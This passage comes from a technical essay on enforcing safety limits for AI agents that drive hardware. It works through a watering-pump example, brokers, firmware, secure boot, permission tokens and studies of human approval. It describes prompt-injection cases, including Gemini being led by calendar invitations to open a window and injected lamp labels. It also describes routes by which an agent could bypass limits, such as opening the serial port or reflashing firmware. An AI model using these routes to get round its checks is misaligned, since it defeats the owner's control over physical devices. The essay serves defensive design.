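Long tool lists also make an agent slower and more expensive to run. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a set-up in which the descriptions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens, the units of text a model processes, before the agent had read any request. Filtering the list can help. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites a system that showed the model fewer tools and cut execution time by up to 70% on small computers. The broker must still refuse any tool the agent has no permission to use, even if that tool is left off the model's list.

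These problems don't arise for a pump board with four or five operations. The danger there is having too few, because a small set has to be general to be useful. *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026) describes a robot with five basic operations: move to a point, move by a distance, grasp, release and wait. When the researchers removed the ready-made skills, the model could still combine these operations to do simple jobs, such as wiping a surface with back-and-forth moves, but it chose the distances and forces itself. A broker that receives only "move 20 cm left" has no way to distinguish wiping the table from knocking a glass off it. A "wipe" operation could at least keep the arm inside a marked area.

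A system can avoid the trade-off by having more permissions than tools. In Animus, the model has a single `gpio_set` tool, but each named output has its own time limit. A broker could likewise offer one "switch" tool and give the pump, heater and lamp separate permissions and budgets.

Another approach is to give the agent general tools that work only on data. Shah and colleagues let their agents write Python scripts to analyse saved measurements, but the scripts can't open a USB device, serial port or network connection. The agents can affect the radio equipment only through the limited tools.

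They compared this arrangement with direct access by having six models try each of four radio tasks once in each condition. The models completed 13 of 24 runs with direct access and 19 of 24 with the limited tools. On the hardest task, one model succeeded with direct access and five succeeded with the limited tools. Some direct-access runs also transmitted at up to about 19 decibels above the requested power, or nearly 80 times as much, while every run with the limited tools used the requested power. These results suggest that limits don't have to make an agent less useful. But the limited version also included expert notes and automatic checks that identified the faulty device, so the improvement can't be attributed to the tools alone.

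Each extra operation also needs an accurate description. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found 3,449 cases in which a description gave the wrong meaning for an argument. On the pump board, such an error could lead an agent to send 5, mistakenly believing it meant millilitres. Models can do some of the writing. Wang and colleagues used a model to turn existing control code for the spectrum analyser into a new set of tools, which worked when they tested it on the instrument. But a model is unlikely to find the size of the tray in a pump's control code.

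### Who knows the right limits

The knowledge needed to set a limit is usually spread among several people. The manufacturer knows the pump's flow rate and how long its motor can run without overheating. Only the developer knows that the tray holds 600 ml and has a laptop next to it. Regulators also set some limits, including the radio rules that Shah and colleagues had to follow.

Anthropic's MHS tries to collect knowledge about a device in its driver. Users can describe the device in ordinary language or let an agent interview them about it. The driver then produces a file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust, and which safety limits apply. This could capture facts that would otherwise stay in a paper manual or someone's memory, such as the weight of a robot arm.

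A person should still check the numerical limits. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning needs expert oversight. When samples foamed during a test at the drug company Genentech, researchers had to help Claude see that the resulting errors were physical failures, not software bugs. A model with that weakness could easily miss a limit that an experienced technician would find obvious.

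The developer can measure most of the numbers for the pump board. They can run the pump into a jug for ten seconds to find its flow rate, and stop it many times to find how long stopping takes. The budget should use the longest stopping time plus a margin, because the average would be too short about half the time.

If a limit is too strict, the broker refuses legitimate requests, and a frustrated developer may remove the limit or give the agent direct access to the serial port. An overly loose limit may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. Limits also become outdated. If the developer fits a pump that delivers 60 ml per second and forgets to update the broker, a permitted 17 seconds of pumping adds 1,020 ml.

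A limit can also rely on a check that doesn't match what the hardware needs. In the hardest task Shah and colleagues set, their automatic checks allowed larger timing errors than the commercial receiver did. When they also asked the agents to reduce the transmitter tag's power use, some changes could pass the checks and still stop the receiver from decoding anything. The number of models that completed the task with the limited tools fell from five of six to one, while two succeeded with direct access. The extra work also used up time, so the mismatch explains only part of the fall.

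Another possible weakness in their safety limits is that the system calculates some transmissions from values declared in firmware that the agent writes. If those values are wrong, the calculation will be wrong too. For the same reason, the pump's broker shouldn't accept the agent's own figure for how much water is in the tray.

The hardest mistake to spot is a missing limit. The first version of Yang's protocol could restrict numbers but not the length or content of text. In the prompt-injection tests, models usually put the attacker's text into the lamp's label, and the broker accepted it. Yang discovered this only by running the models' actual calls through the checks. Adding the two missing limits took 12 lines of code and raised the share of rejected calls in that set from 30% to 50%. In a larger set of tests, the broker rejected 78% of calls but still accepted 35 of 160.

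## Where the limits are enforced

The developer can put the pump's 5-second maximum in the model's instructions, the agent program, the broker or the firmware. A switch in the pump's supply can do a similar job. These options fail in different ways and have access to different information about what is happening.

### From the model's instructions to the pump's wiring

The weakest place to enforce a limit is in the model's instructions. nanoFramework's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) sample*, which turns an ESP32 into an MCP server for a lamp, lists "safety checks" among its features. The check is an instruction in the `turn_on` tool's description to confirm the lamp's location first. This works in the sample conversation, where the user asks for the light in the main room, and the model finds that the lamp is in the kitchen and asks what the user meant. But the code behind `turn_on` doesn't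 check the location, so the lamp still turns on if the model skips that step or follows an injected instruction.

A limit set in the model's instructions can be broken by compromising only the model's judgement. However, the model has the most information about the user's purpose because it receives the whole conversation. It might detect that the user wants the soil to dry out before repotting, which no other layer could. Instructions are therefore useful for avoiding mistakes but are a poor last defence. In SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, Marcus Fowler of the security company Darktrace Federal notes that government guidance for industrial equipment urges caution about basing safety decisions on language models.

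A rule in the agent program still applies when the model is misled. It fails if someone changes the program's settings, or if the agent finds a route the program doesn't check, such as a script that opens the port. The program has the name and arguments of each tool call and can prompt the user, but its information about the tray is only second-hand.

A broker's limits fail if an attacker controls the broker, its configuration or the port it holds. On the developer's laptop, anyone with administrator rights controls all three. The developer could plug the board into a separate small computer and run the broker there, so that an attacker on the laptop could only make requests. A broker suits limits that depend on history or on several agents, such as the water budget, but its information is always slightly old, as the conveyor experiments showed.

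Firmware has access to the current sensor readings and the pump's actual running time. Its limits still hold when the laptop is compromised, unless the laptop can replace the firmware. A float switch in the pump's supply responds only to the water level, so it can't enforce a budget or distinguish between agents. It fails only if someone tampers with the wiring or the switch sticks.

A limit therefore usually belongs as close to the hardware as possible, in a component that has the information needed to enforce it. The 5-second maximum needs only a clock, so the firmware can enforce it. The broker has to enforce a rule that only one agent may water, because the firmware can't tell which agent sent a command.

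### The Device Context Protocol

Yang's Device Context Protocol (DCP) keeps the device simple and puts the checks in a broker on the host, which Yang calls the Bridge. The Bridge receives ordinary MCP tool calls and turns each permitted one into a short binary message:

| Part of the message | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 1 byte | Always 1 so far |
| Kind | 1 byte | Call, reply, event, error or dry run |
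| Sequence number | 2 bytes | A number that the reply repeats |
| Operation | 2 bytes | A checksum of the operation's name |
| Arguments | Typically 13 to 29 bytes | Names and values in CBOR, a compact binary relative of JSON |
| Signature (optional) | 16 bytes | A code computed from the message and a shared secret |

Setting a lamp's brightness to 50 percent takes 19 bytes, or 35 with a signature. Yang estimates that the same request takes about 180 bytes in MCP.

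A file called the manifest lists the device's operations. It can specify a type, a unit and a range for each argument, and it can require a capability, a short label such as `lamp.write`, for each operation. The agent's session holds a signed token with its capabilities and an expiry time. On every call, before sending anything to the device, the Bridge verifies the token, checks that the operation exists and that the session has any capability it requires, and compares the arguments with the manifest.

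The device does much less. Its firmware looks up the function for the operation's number and returns an error if there isn't one. Yang's specification also lets the device check ranges and signatures, but requires neither if the Bridge enforces the ranges and capabilities.

Yang measured the firmware's size by compiling a lamp program and subtracting the size of an empty one. DCP added 27.6 KB of stored program and 0.6 KB of working memory. The original target, set before Yang added signature checking, was under 16 KB of stored program. Yang cites 74 KB of peak memory for IoT-MCP, an earlier project that runs MCP on small boards. The comparison favors DCP because the 0.6 KB is only what DCP's own layer reserves in advance, while the 74 KB is peak memory during use. The complete lamp program reserves 22.7 KB of working memory.

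Thirteen test exchanges passed on both an ESP32 and an ESP32-S3 board. They included an out-of-range value and an unknown operation. The code also compiles for several related chips, but Yang hasn't run it on them yet.

Yang timed 1,000 calls on each connection. A round trip took 0.02 milliseconds with no physical link and about 15.6 milliseconds over a serial port. The serial link and the host's scheduling account for nearly all the delay, so the checks made no visible difference.

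The largest experiment tested which tool calls the checks reject. Yang wrote ten prompts for each of six categories: out-of-range values, confused units, wrong types, unknown operations, forbidden operations and prompt injection. Five models received each prompt three times. These 900 attempts produced 675 usable tool calls, and Yang excluded attempts that produced no call. Yang then ran the calls through four sets of checks: DCP's Bridge, plain MCP schemas, IoT-MCP's schemas, and a description in OpenAPI, a standard for web services, that included limits and permissions.

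The injection prompts used seven templates from AgentDojo, an existing benchmark. Of the 160 calls they produced, 153 would have put the attacker's text into the lamp's label and 7 would have rebooted the lamp. DCP stopped all 7 reboots and 118 of the label changes. The two MCP versions stopped about 1% of the 160 calls.

OpenAPI matched DCP in every category. Yang treats this as a success because DCP's firmware is about a thousand times smaller than software for serving OpenAPI. But the rejections happened in the Bridge, a Python program on the host, not in the firmware. A host could run OpenAPI-style checks in front of the same firmware and reject the same calls. The experiment is good evidence for declaring permissions and limits, whichever format a broker uses, but it is little evidence of how well a small device could protect itself.

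### What DCP's threat model leaves out

Because the Bridge is the only required safeguard, a program that opens the serial port itself can send the pump any command the firmware accepts. Signatures help if the firmware verifies them and the program doesn't have the signing secret. An attacker who controls the host can probably get the secret, since the Bridge uses it to sign messages.

Signatures also don't necessarily prevent replayed messages on shared connections. The signature covers the sequence number, but the specification doesn't require a device to reject a number it has already received. Someone who recorded a signed "run the pump" message could probably send it again and get another 5 seconds of water.

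Device Context Protocol's *Security policy* excludes attacks that need physical access to the device, attacks that block the connection, and misuse of a legitimately granted capability. Blocking the connection matters more for hardware than for most software, because an attacker who jams the link can keep an "off" command from arriving. The firmware should therefore time each run itself.

The specification doesn't cover harm from legitimately granted capabilities, such as a tray that overflows after several permitted runs. Yang acknowledges that tokens can't yet restrict particular arguments or how often an agent calls an operation. The specification also excludes firmware updates and authentication between the model and the Bridge. Yang leaves that authentication to the agent program.

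### Animus and the 5-second pump

Animus puts the limits on the board. The agent program connects over Wi-Fi directly to the board's own MCP server, with no broker in between. Espressif's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes a component for building similar servers, with example controls for volume and brightness. Animus differs in that one part of its firmware handles all access to the pins and contains the limits. According to APUS227, no message over the network can change the limits while the board is running.

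A compromised laptop can therefore switch the pump on, but can't make a run last longer than 5 seconds. A password-like token for requests is optional, and on a board without one, other devices on the same Wi-Fi can probably run the pump too. Animus rejects requests that a browser marks as coming from a non-local website, which stops a malicious page from using the developer's browser to reach the board.

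APUS227's description gives no limit on repeated calls. It mentions no wait between runs, running total, or maximum number of calls, and it doesn't specify whether a second "on" during a run restarts the timer. Repeated runs can therefore still overfill the tray.

A mandatory wait between runs, set in the firmware, would fix this. If the tray drains at 90 ml an hour, the slow rate used for the water budget, each 150 ml run takes 100 minutes to drain. With a 100-minute wait after every run, a tray that starts empty never holds more than 150 ml. The firmware also has to enforce the wait after a restart, or an agent that can reset the board can skip it. The simplest way to do this is to begin every start-up with the full wait.

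A running total is less restrictive, because it allows several runs in a row as long as the total stays under the limit. progressive-automations-python's *Source code for progressive_automations_python.duty_cycle* does something similar for motorised lifting equipment. It checks each move against a limit on continuous running and tracks how much of the motor's allowed running time earlier moves have used. But it runs on the host, so a program that talks to the motor directly bypasses it. APUS227 also plans a button on the board that a person would press to confirm an action, so runs could repeat only as often as someone approved them.

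### Keeping the firmware in place

An agent that can load a different program onto the board can remove all of these firmware limits. ZeroClaw's *Hardware Peripherals Design* describes a mode in which a user asks for new firmware in a chat message and the agent writes it to the board through a debug probe. If the pump board ran Animus, an agent with that tool could remove the 5-second timer in one step.

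Secure boot prevents this by making the chip run only signed programs. Espressif's *Secure Boot v2* describes the process for its ESP32-H2 chip. The process relies on a fingerprint of the developer's public key, stored in eFuses, which are bits in the chip that can change only once.

1. At power-on, a program built permanently into the chip reads the bootloader and the public key attached to it. It compares the key's fingerprint with the one in the eFuses.
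2. If they match, it uses the key to verify the bootloader's signature, and runs the bootloader only if the signature is valid.
3. The bootloader verifies the pump program in the same way. If that fails, it looks for another correctly signed program and runs nothing if there is none.

The chip also verifies updates that arrive over the network. The private key, which makes the signatures, never has to be on the board.

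A signature shows that someone with the key approved the program, but not what the program does. A version from before the developer added the pump's timer is still correctly signed, so an agent that found a copy could load it. The developer can block old versions by moving to a new key and permanently revoking the old one. A bug in the signed program could also let an attacker run other code without replacing the program.

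By default, Espressif's build tools keep the private signing key on the machine that builds the firmware, where an agent with a shell could use it. For production, Espressif suggests a separate signing server or a hardware module that signs files without revealing the key. Either helps only if each file must pass a test or get a person's approval before it is signed.

Flash encryption makes the stored program unreadable to someone who copies the memory chip, but it doesn't show who wrote the program. Espressif's *Flash Encryption* describes two modes for the original ESP32. Development mode still accepts new unencrypted firmware over the serial port, so an agent could load a program that reads out everything the chip can decrypt. Release mode accepts unencrypted firmware only through an update over the network. Without secure boot, an agent that can use that update route can still replace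 the program.

Encryption may also not cover the secret the developer cares about most. In Espressif's sample log, the chip encrypts the application by default but not the section marked as Wi-Fi data, so the developer has to protect the stored Wi-Fi password separately.

Debug ports need to be disabled too, since a probe can bypass the firmware's limits without replacing the firmware. In the same sample log, the chip disables its debug port the first time it starts with encryption on. For production, Espressif recommends eFuses that permanently disable both the debug pins and the built-in USB debugger.

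These protections suit a finished product much better than a board on which an agent is still developing firmware. Every new version needs a signature, and once the debug port is closed, nobody can use a probe to find out why a program crashed. In the original ESP32's development mode, the developer can load unencrypted firmware only three more times after the first encryption. The chip tracks this with seven eFuse bits, of which the first encryption uses one and each later round of loading and encrypting uses two. The developer can avoid the limit by using a command that encrypts the program while loading it.

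Mistakes are also permanent. In *ESP32-S3 secure boot 2 after develoment (new signing key), revoke fuse burnt?*, a question on an ESP32 forum, a developer describes trying to replace a development key and finding the two spare key slots already revoked. This may have happened because Espressif's software revokes unused slots by default, to prevent an attacker from adding a key later. *Secure Boot*, a guide from the security company Thistle, calls for two new boards, one for development and one for production.

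That division would work for the pump board. The agent could develop on an open board with an LED in place of the pump. The board that controls the real pump would accept only firmware signed on a machine the agent can't reach.

### Protection that doesn't depend on the program

A watchdog is a timer that a working program has to keep resetting. If the program crashes or freezes, the timer runs out and the watchdog restarts the processor or switches something off. Most microcontrollers have one built in, but the firmware controls its settings, so new firmware can often turn it off. A restart also doesn't guarantee that the pump stops, because it may leave the output pin in an undefined state. The circuit then needs a resistor to hold the pump's transistor off.

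A separate watchdog is more reliable. *IO safety* describes one for competition robots that runs in an FPGA, a configurable circuit that works independently of the team's program. It disables the motor outputs unless it receives confirmation that an "enable" message arrived within the last 125 milliseconds. Other motor controllers get a stop message over a shared cable, and stop by themselves if "keep-alive" messages cease for 220 milliseconds. The software checks the watchdog every 20 milliseconds, so even if the stop message gets lost, these motors should stop within about 125 + 20 + 220 = 365 milliseconds. The pump would deliver 11 ml in that time.

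But a watchdog trips only when the connection goes silent, so it won't stop an agent that keeps sending bad commands, such as repeated requests for water.

Limit switches respond to a physical position. One wired into a motor's supply can cut the power before a moving part reaches the end of its track and hits the frame. The switches on ordinary 3D printers don't do this, because they only send a signal to the firmware. Likewise, the float switch can stop the pump by itself only if it is wired into the pump's supply. *INDUSTRIAL PUMP CONTROLLER v3.2* (2026), a hobby program for an Arduino, uses float switches as inputs to the firmware instead. It waits for a steady signal for 10 seconds before responding, and at its stated flow of about 50 litres a minute, roughly 8 litres can arrive in that time. That may be fine for its 1,000-litre tank, but replacing the firmware removes the protection.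 (Its other limit, a maximum run of 20 minutes, is just long enough to fill the tank from empty.)

A thermal fuse protects the heater. It sits against the heating element, in series with its power supply, and melts open at a fixed temperature. Software can't switch the heater back on until someone replaces the fuse, which is inconvenient. A thermostat switch that closes again after cooling is more convenient, but firmware that has lost control could keep reheating the heater to the cutoff temperature indefinitely.

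A hard-wired emergency stop lets a person cut the power. The button normally keeps a circuit closed, which holds on the relay that powers the pump and heater. Pressing the button opens the circuit, as does a broken wire, so the most likely wiring fault also stops the machine. The relay needs a separate reset, because the firmware may still be holding its output on and releasing the button could otherwise restart the pump. An emergency stop also needs a person nearby, and if they take 10 seconds to notice the problem and reach the button, the pump delivers 300 ml in that time.

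For any of these devices to be independent of software, it has to detect the danger with its own sensor and cut the power directly, with no setting that the agent can change. It also mustn't share a weakness with the limit it backs up. Suppose the broker's limit and the firmware's limit each fail in 1% of attacks. If the failures are unrelated, both fail in 0.01%. But if in another 0.5% of attacks the agent gets a shell from which it can bypass the broker and replace the firmware, then

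P(both fail) ≈ 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.0051

or about 0.5%, some fifty times as often. A float switch in the supply doesn't share that weakness, because a shell gives the agent no way to alter it.

Cutting the power has to remove the danger, but if the pump's reservoir stands higher than the tray, water may keep siphoning through the hose after the pump stops. The developer could place the reservoir lower or add a valve that closes when it loses power. A smaller reservoir also helps. If it holds 500 ml, one filling can't overflow an empty tray and can never spill more than 500 ml.

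### Which limits survive on the pump board

In the table, a misled model is assumed to make the most harmful requests its tools allow. A compromised laptop is one on which an attacker has administrator rights, and the board is plugged into it unless otherwise noted. Replaced firmware means that the board is running a program chosen by the attacker.

| Limit | Misled model | Compromised laptop | Replaced firmware |
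|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep runs short" in the model's instructions | No | No | No |
| Agent program asks the user before each run | Yes, if the user reads the request | No | No |
| 5-second maximum and water budget in a broker on the laptop | Yes, if the agent can't open the port itself | No | No |
| The same broker on a separate computer that holds the board | Yes | Yes, if the laptop can't log in there or reach the board another way | No |
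| 5-second timer and waiting time in the firmware | Yes, if the agent has no tool for loading firmware or using a debug probe | Only with secure boot, a closed debug port and a signing key kept elsewhere | No |
| Float switch in the pump's supply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermal fuse on the heater | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hard-wired emergency stop | Yes, if someone presses it | Yes, if someone presses it | Yes, if someone presses it |

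## Granting, tracing and withdrawing authority

Limits on an operation apply to every agent that can call it. The developer also has to decide which agents may call it, for which task and for how long, and needs a way to reverse that decision.

There are four common ways to give an agent permission. A standing list, such as the rules in Codex or Claude Code, applies until someone edits it. In a manifest file, a tool server's author lists what the server needs, and the user agrees to it. A human approval usually covers a single request. A signed token specifies an action and an expiry time, and a broker can check it without asking anyone.

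The main difference is how much authority remains after the agent finishes the job. If a standing list lets an agent run the pump, the agent still has that permission at night, when nobody has asked for water and an injected instruction could make it run the pump.

### Permissions declared in advance

Android phones require each app to list the permissions it wants. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to MCP servers. Each server's manifest lists the capabilities it needs from a set of fewer than twenty, such as reading files, running commands or using the camera. When the server starts, the user limits these capabilities to particular folders or web addresses. AgentBound then runs the server in a container that holds only those folders, behind a firewall that allows only those addresses.

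Most existing servers have no manifest, so the researchers had language models draft one for each of 296 popular servers. They asked the developers of 96 servers to check the drafts and reported an accuracy of 80.9%. That figure comes from only 21 verdicts, 17 of them favourable, because most developers did not reply.

AgentBound's security was tested against 14 malicious servers from two public collections. Its container stopped eight and part of a ninth, but five got past it. One of these told the agent to change the recipient of a cryptocurrency payment. The container couldn't prevent this because the payment tool was still contacting a network address it had permission to use. AgentBound added 0.09 to 0.43 seconds to a server's start-up and less than a millisecond to each later operation.

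None of these tests involved a physical device, and the vocabulary has no entry for a serial port, a USB device or a motor. Some of the 296 servers control Android phones connected by cable, and their manifests have to request permission to run commands, the same entry a shell would need. A container can be given access to a device such as a camera, but Bühler and colleagues describe that access as "all-or-nothing". For the pump board, the vocabulary would need separate entries for reading the moisture and running the pump, and a broker outside the container would have to enforce them.

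AC4A, the system by Sharma and Grossman, works at a finer scale. Each permission combines a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. The application's author supplies a function that works out which permissions a call needs. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the agent already has:

Remaining = Need − (Have₁ ∪ Have₂ ∪ …)

The call goes through only if nothing remains. In a greenhouse with many pumps, a developer could use this to let an agent run only pump 1 on bench 2.

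Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a game of tic-tac-toe and on a flight booking that used a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. AC4A blocked the requests it should have blocked, but they chose those requests themselves. They reported no figures for attack success, lost tasks or delay, and they didn't test it on a physical device.

Two features of AC4A would cause problems with hardware. It can't yet compare numbers, so a purchase under $200 needs its own entry in the list of resources, as would a pump run under 5 seconds. When an agent uses a web page, AC4A hides the parts the agent has no permission to use, but anything nobody has mapped to a permission stays visible. On a device's control page, that could include a "start pump" button.

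### Tokens for a single call

*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) replaces lasting permissions with short-lived tokens. Before each call, the agent's tool interface requests a token from a policy engine. The token specifies the agent, session, action, resource and declared purpose. A separate gateway checks the token before forwarding the call to the tool. In a sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

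The policy engine issues a token only if the request passes seven checks. One compares the declared purpose with a list of permitted purposes. Another prevents an agent from holding a dangerous combination of permissions, such as access to private data and a way to send it outside. Some tokens also have prerequisites. The banking policy, for example, requires an agent to hold a token for reading the balance before it can get one for sending money.

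The tests used simulated software tasks from two collections. AgentDojo supplied 949 tasks with instructions planted by an attacker and 97 without, and InjecAgent supplied 1,054 with and 51 without.

| Test and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Drop in clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
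| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Issuing and checking a token took about 0.15 milliseconds in total. These results are strong, but each comes from a single run. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also wrote the AgentDojo policies after reading the task descriptions. A developer who wrote policies before knowing the tasks would probably block more legitimate requests or miss more attacks.

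They didn't test a physical device either, and controlling the pump would require several additions. The prerequisite check could confirm that the agent has a token for reading the water level, but not that the tray has room. The policy language limits the number of calls but has no field for the range of an argument, so the agent could request 300 seconds of pumping in a single permitted call. A token can also expire while the pump is still running. After the token check, the broker would still need its range check, water budget and recent level reading.

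### When a stranger supplies a valid request

Suppose a web page about plant care contains a hidden instruction to run the pump for 5 seconds, and the agent follows it. The request passes the checks because the duration is within the permitted range, the tray has room, and the agent has permission to use the pump. These checks test only what the request would do, so they don't detect that the instruction came from the web page.

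AgentCap addresses this by tracking where arguments come from. The policy marks the user's instructions and certain application data as trusted, and free text from documents and tool results as untrusted. It also lists the arguments that matter most, such as the recipient of a payment. The policy engine refuses the token if a recipient appears only in untrusted text, but the payment can go ahead if the user named the same recipient.

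This depends on the labels being complete. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o succeeded through arguments that the policy didn't protect or through text that it hadn't marked as untrusted.

Tracking the origin of a value is also harder for a pump than for a bank transfer. An account number is long and distinctive, but a pump duration of "5" could match a user's request to check 5 plants, and a check that only compares values might accept it as the user's choice of duration. An agent may also calculate the duration from a moisture reading, so the number doesn't appear in any source. A tool that opens a window may have no arguments to trace. For such tools, the system would have to track which text led the model to make the call, which is difficult because the model processes trusted and untrusted text together.

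*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) shows that this problem already affects devices in people's homes. The researchers sent their own accounts calendar invitations with instructions in the titles. Google's Gemini assistant read the titles when the user asked about upcoming events. After the user's next ordinary reply, it turned on a boiler, switched on lights or opened a window through Google Home. The owner might have given any of these commands, so a limit on their values wouldn't have helped.

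Google had tried to separate the part of the assistant that read the calendar from the part that controlled the home. The calendar part couldn't call the home part, but it passed its output to a coordinating model that could call both. In Miller's terms, the calendar part had no permission to open a window, but it had the authority to do so, because text passing through it could get one opened.

These demonstrations show that the attack was possible but not how often it would work. Nassi and colleagues told Google about it in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to fix it. Google later called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had used them to open a real window. It also said it had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. Such measures could reduce the risks to between very low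 and medium, by the researchers' own scoring.

### What people approve

Confirmation helps only if people reject the wrong requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 actions proposed by an agent doing office work. Half of the actions broke a restriction that the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

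| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 23 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it differently may also have helped, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate actions as the prompts became more detailed. Even with the best prompt, they approved nearly a quarter of unsafe actions.

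Hossain and colleagues recommend that a prompt show the user's original restriction, the exact action as a trusted program recorded it, its combined effect with earlier steps, and the evidence for that effect. A prompt for a physical device should also show the device's present state. "Run pump for 5 seconds?" gives the developer too little information to judge the request. A better prompt would be "Add 150 ml. The tray holds about 500 of 600 ml, measured 20 seconds ago. The pump has run four times this hour." The developer could then see that this run would overfill the tray by about 50 ml. If the developer is in another room, a camera image could also show whether the tray is still under the hose.

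Approval prompts don't always give users enough information to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a command without being able to tell what it would do, for example because it ran a script. In 80, the users had turned the prompts off.

People may also pay less attention over time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the rate doesn't prove carelessness. According to the blog Hyrax, people in an Anthropic test blocked about 17% of deliberately dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it offers an automatic reviewer as the alternative.

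Reviews of AI-written code show a similar trend. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who reviewed such code repeatedly. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on the code fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved during that time, so some of the extra trust may have been justified.

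Asking people to write rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. People who judged every action separately allowed about 40% of the excessive ones. People who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data allowed about 60%. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the excessive actions when asked.

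For the pump, it would be better to request approval rarely and have each approval cover a fixed amount of water. The developer could approve up to 300 ml for the afternoon, and the broker would count the runs. One approval for several runs seems reasonable because the budget limits the water. NVIDIA warns against letting one approval cover many later actions, but its advice concerns actions that break out of a sandbox, where nothing else limits the damage. Each firmware update should still need its own approval.

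People approve requests too slowly to control a machine while it is moving. They took a median of 33 seconds with the best prompt, and the pump delivers 990 ml in that time. A controller that keeps a robot arm steady may make hundreds of corrections a second, so a person can approve the movement and its limits beforehand but not each correction. The tray can also fill up while the developer is reading the prompt, so the broker has to repeat its checks after the approval.

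### Taking a permission away

Withdrawing a permission doesn't stop a motor that is already running. AgentCap's gateway checks whether a token is still valid just before it forwards a call, so revoking the token during a 5-second run affects only later calls. Direct access can be harder to withdraw. If the developer removes an account from the `dialout` group, a program that already has the serial port open can keep using it until the developer ends the program or unplugs the board.

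Withdrawing permissions can cause a flood, just as cancelling a task can. If the developer revokes all the agent's permissions between its "on" and "off" calls, the broker refuses the "off" call, so the water keeps running.

When a broker withdraws an agent's authority over a device, it should refuse new requests, discard any that are waiting, put the device into a safe state and then read the device to confirm that this worked. If the broker has failed, someone can still use the hard-wired emergency stop.

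Removing a permission may not withdraw access if another permission overlaps it. In AC4A, a user might grant access to October and later to the whole year. Removing the October permission then changes nothing, because the year permission still covers that month. The same could happen with one permission for pump 1 and another for every pump on the bench. After removing a permission, the developer should check whether the agent's other permissions still allow the same request.

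AgentCap can also withdraw permissions automatically. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every refused request or other anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7:

0.8 → 0.56 → 0.392 → 0.274

By default, the agent loses its permissions to change things after the second anomaly and all its permissions after the third. This could stop an attacker who keeps probing for a weakness. But recovery is slow, because each normal outcome raises the score by only 1% of its distance from 1. After a single anomaly, it takes 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so one refusal would block further payments until the score recovered. Under a similar rule, an agent that made one mistake and used the pump board three times a day could lose access to the pump for almost four weeks. Switching the pump or heater off should never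 depend on such a score.

### Passing authority on and keeping a record

An agent may give part of its job to another agent. In AgentCap, the first agent can create a token for the second, with the same action and resource but no greater authority. If b is the number of permitted calls, e the expiry time and d the number of times that agents can still pass the authority on, the new token must satisfy:

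b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The gateway checks the whole chain of tokens back to the original, so revoking any token also disables those created from it. In controlled tests, it rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in another session.

The published rule compares each new token only with the one it came from. Suppose the developer permits an agent three 5-second runs, or 450 ml in total. If the agent gives two other agents a three-run token each, both tokens satisfy the rule. Unless the software deducts those runs from a shared total, the three agents could add 1,350 ml between them. The tray's shared water budget would prevent this.

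Delegation also makes good records more important, because the agent that ran the pump may not be the one the developer authorised. AgentCap records each decision in the same step that makes it and includes the record's identifier in the token, so someone investigating a flood could trace the pump's use back to the original permission. AgentCap also records refusals and the reasons for them, which HACP doesn't require.

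For hardware, the record must also show what the device did. An approved request to run the pump for 5 seconds doesn't show whether the pump stopped on time. If the board reports the actual running time and the water level before and after, the developer can tell whether the agent asked for too much water or a relay stuck.

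## Interfaces for robots

The pump board runs one program with a few operations, but a robot usually runs many programs at once, for its cameras, map, wheels and arm. An agent's request may pass through several of them before anything moves. Permissions for a robot must therefore cover the traffic between its programs as well as the agent's requests.

### ROS 2 and the bridges to it

Much of the research on agents and robots uses ROS 2 (Robot Operating System), a framework that connects a robot's programs to each other. The programs communicate in three ways:

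- A **topic** carries a stream of messages. Wheel controllers commonly take their speed commands from a topic named `/cmd_vel`, so any program that can publish there can drive the robot.
- A **service** handles a single request and reply, such as clearing a map.
- An **action** handles a job that takes time, such as driving to another room. One program sends a goal, and another accepts or rejects it, reports progress and returns a result.

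Programs also have parameters, which are settings such as a maximum speed.

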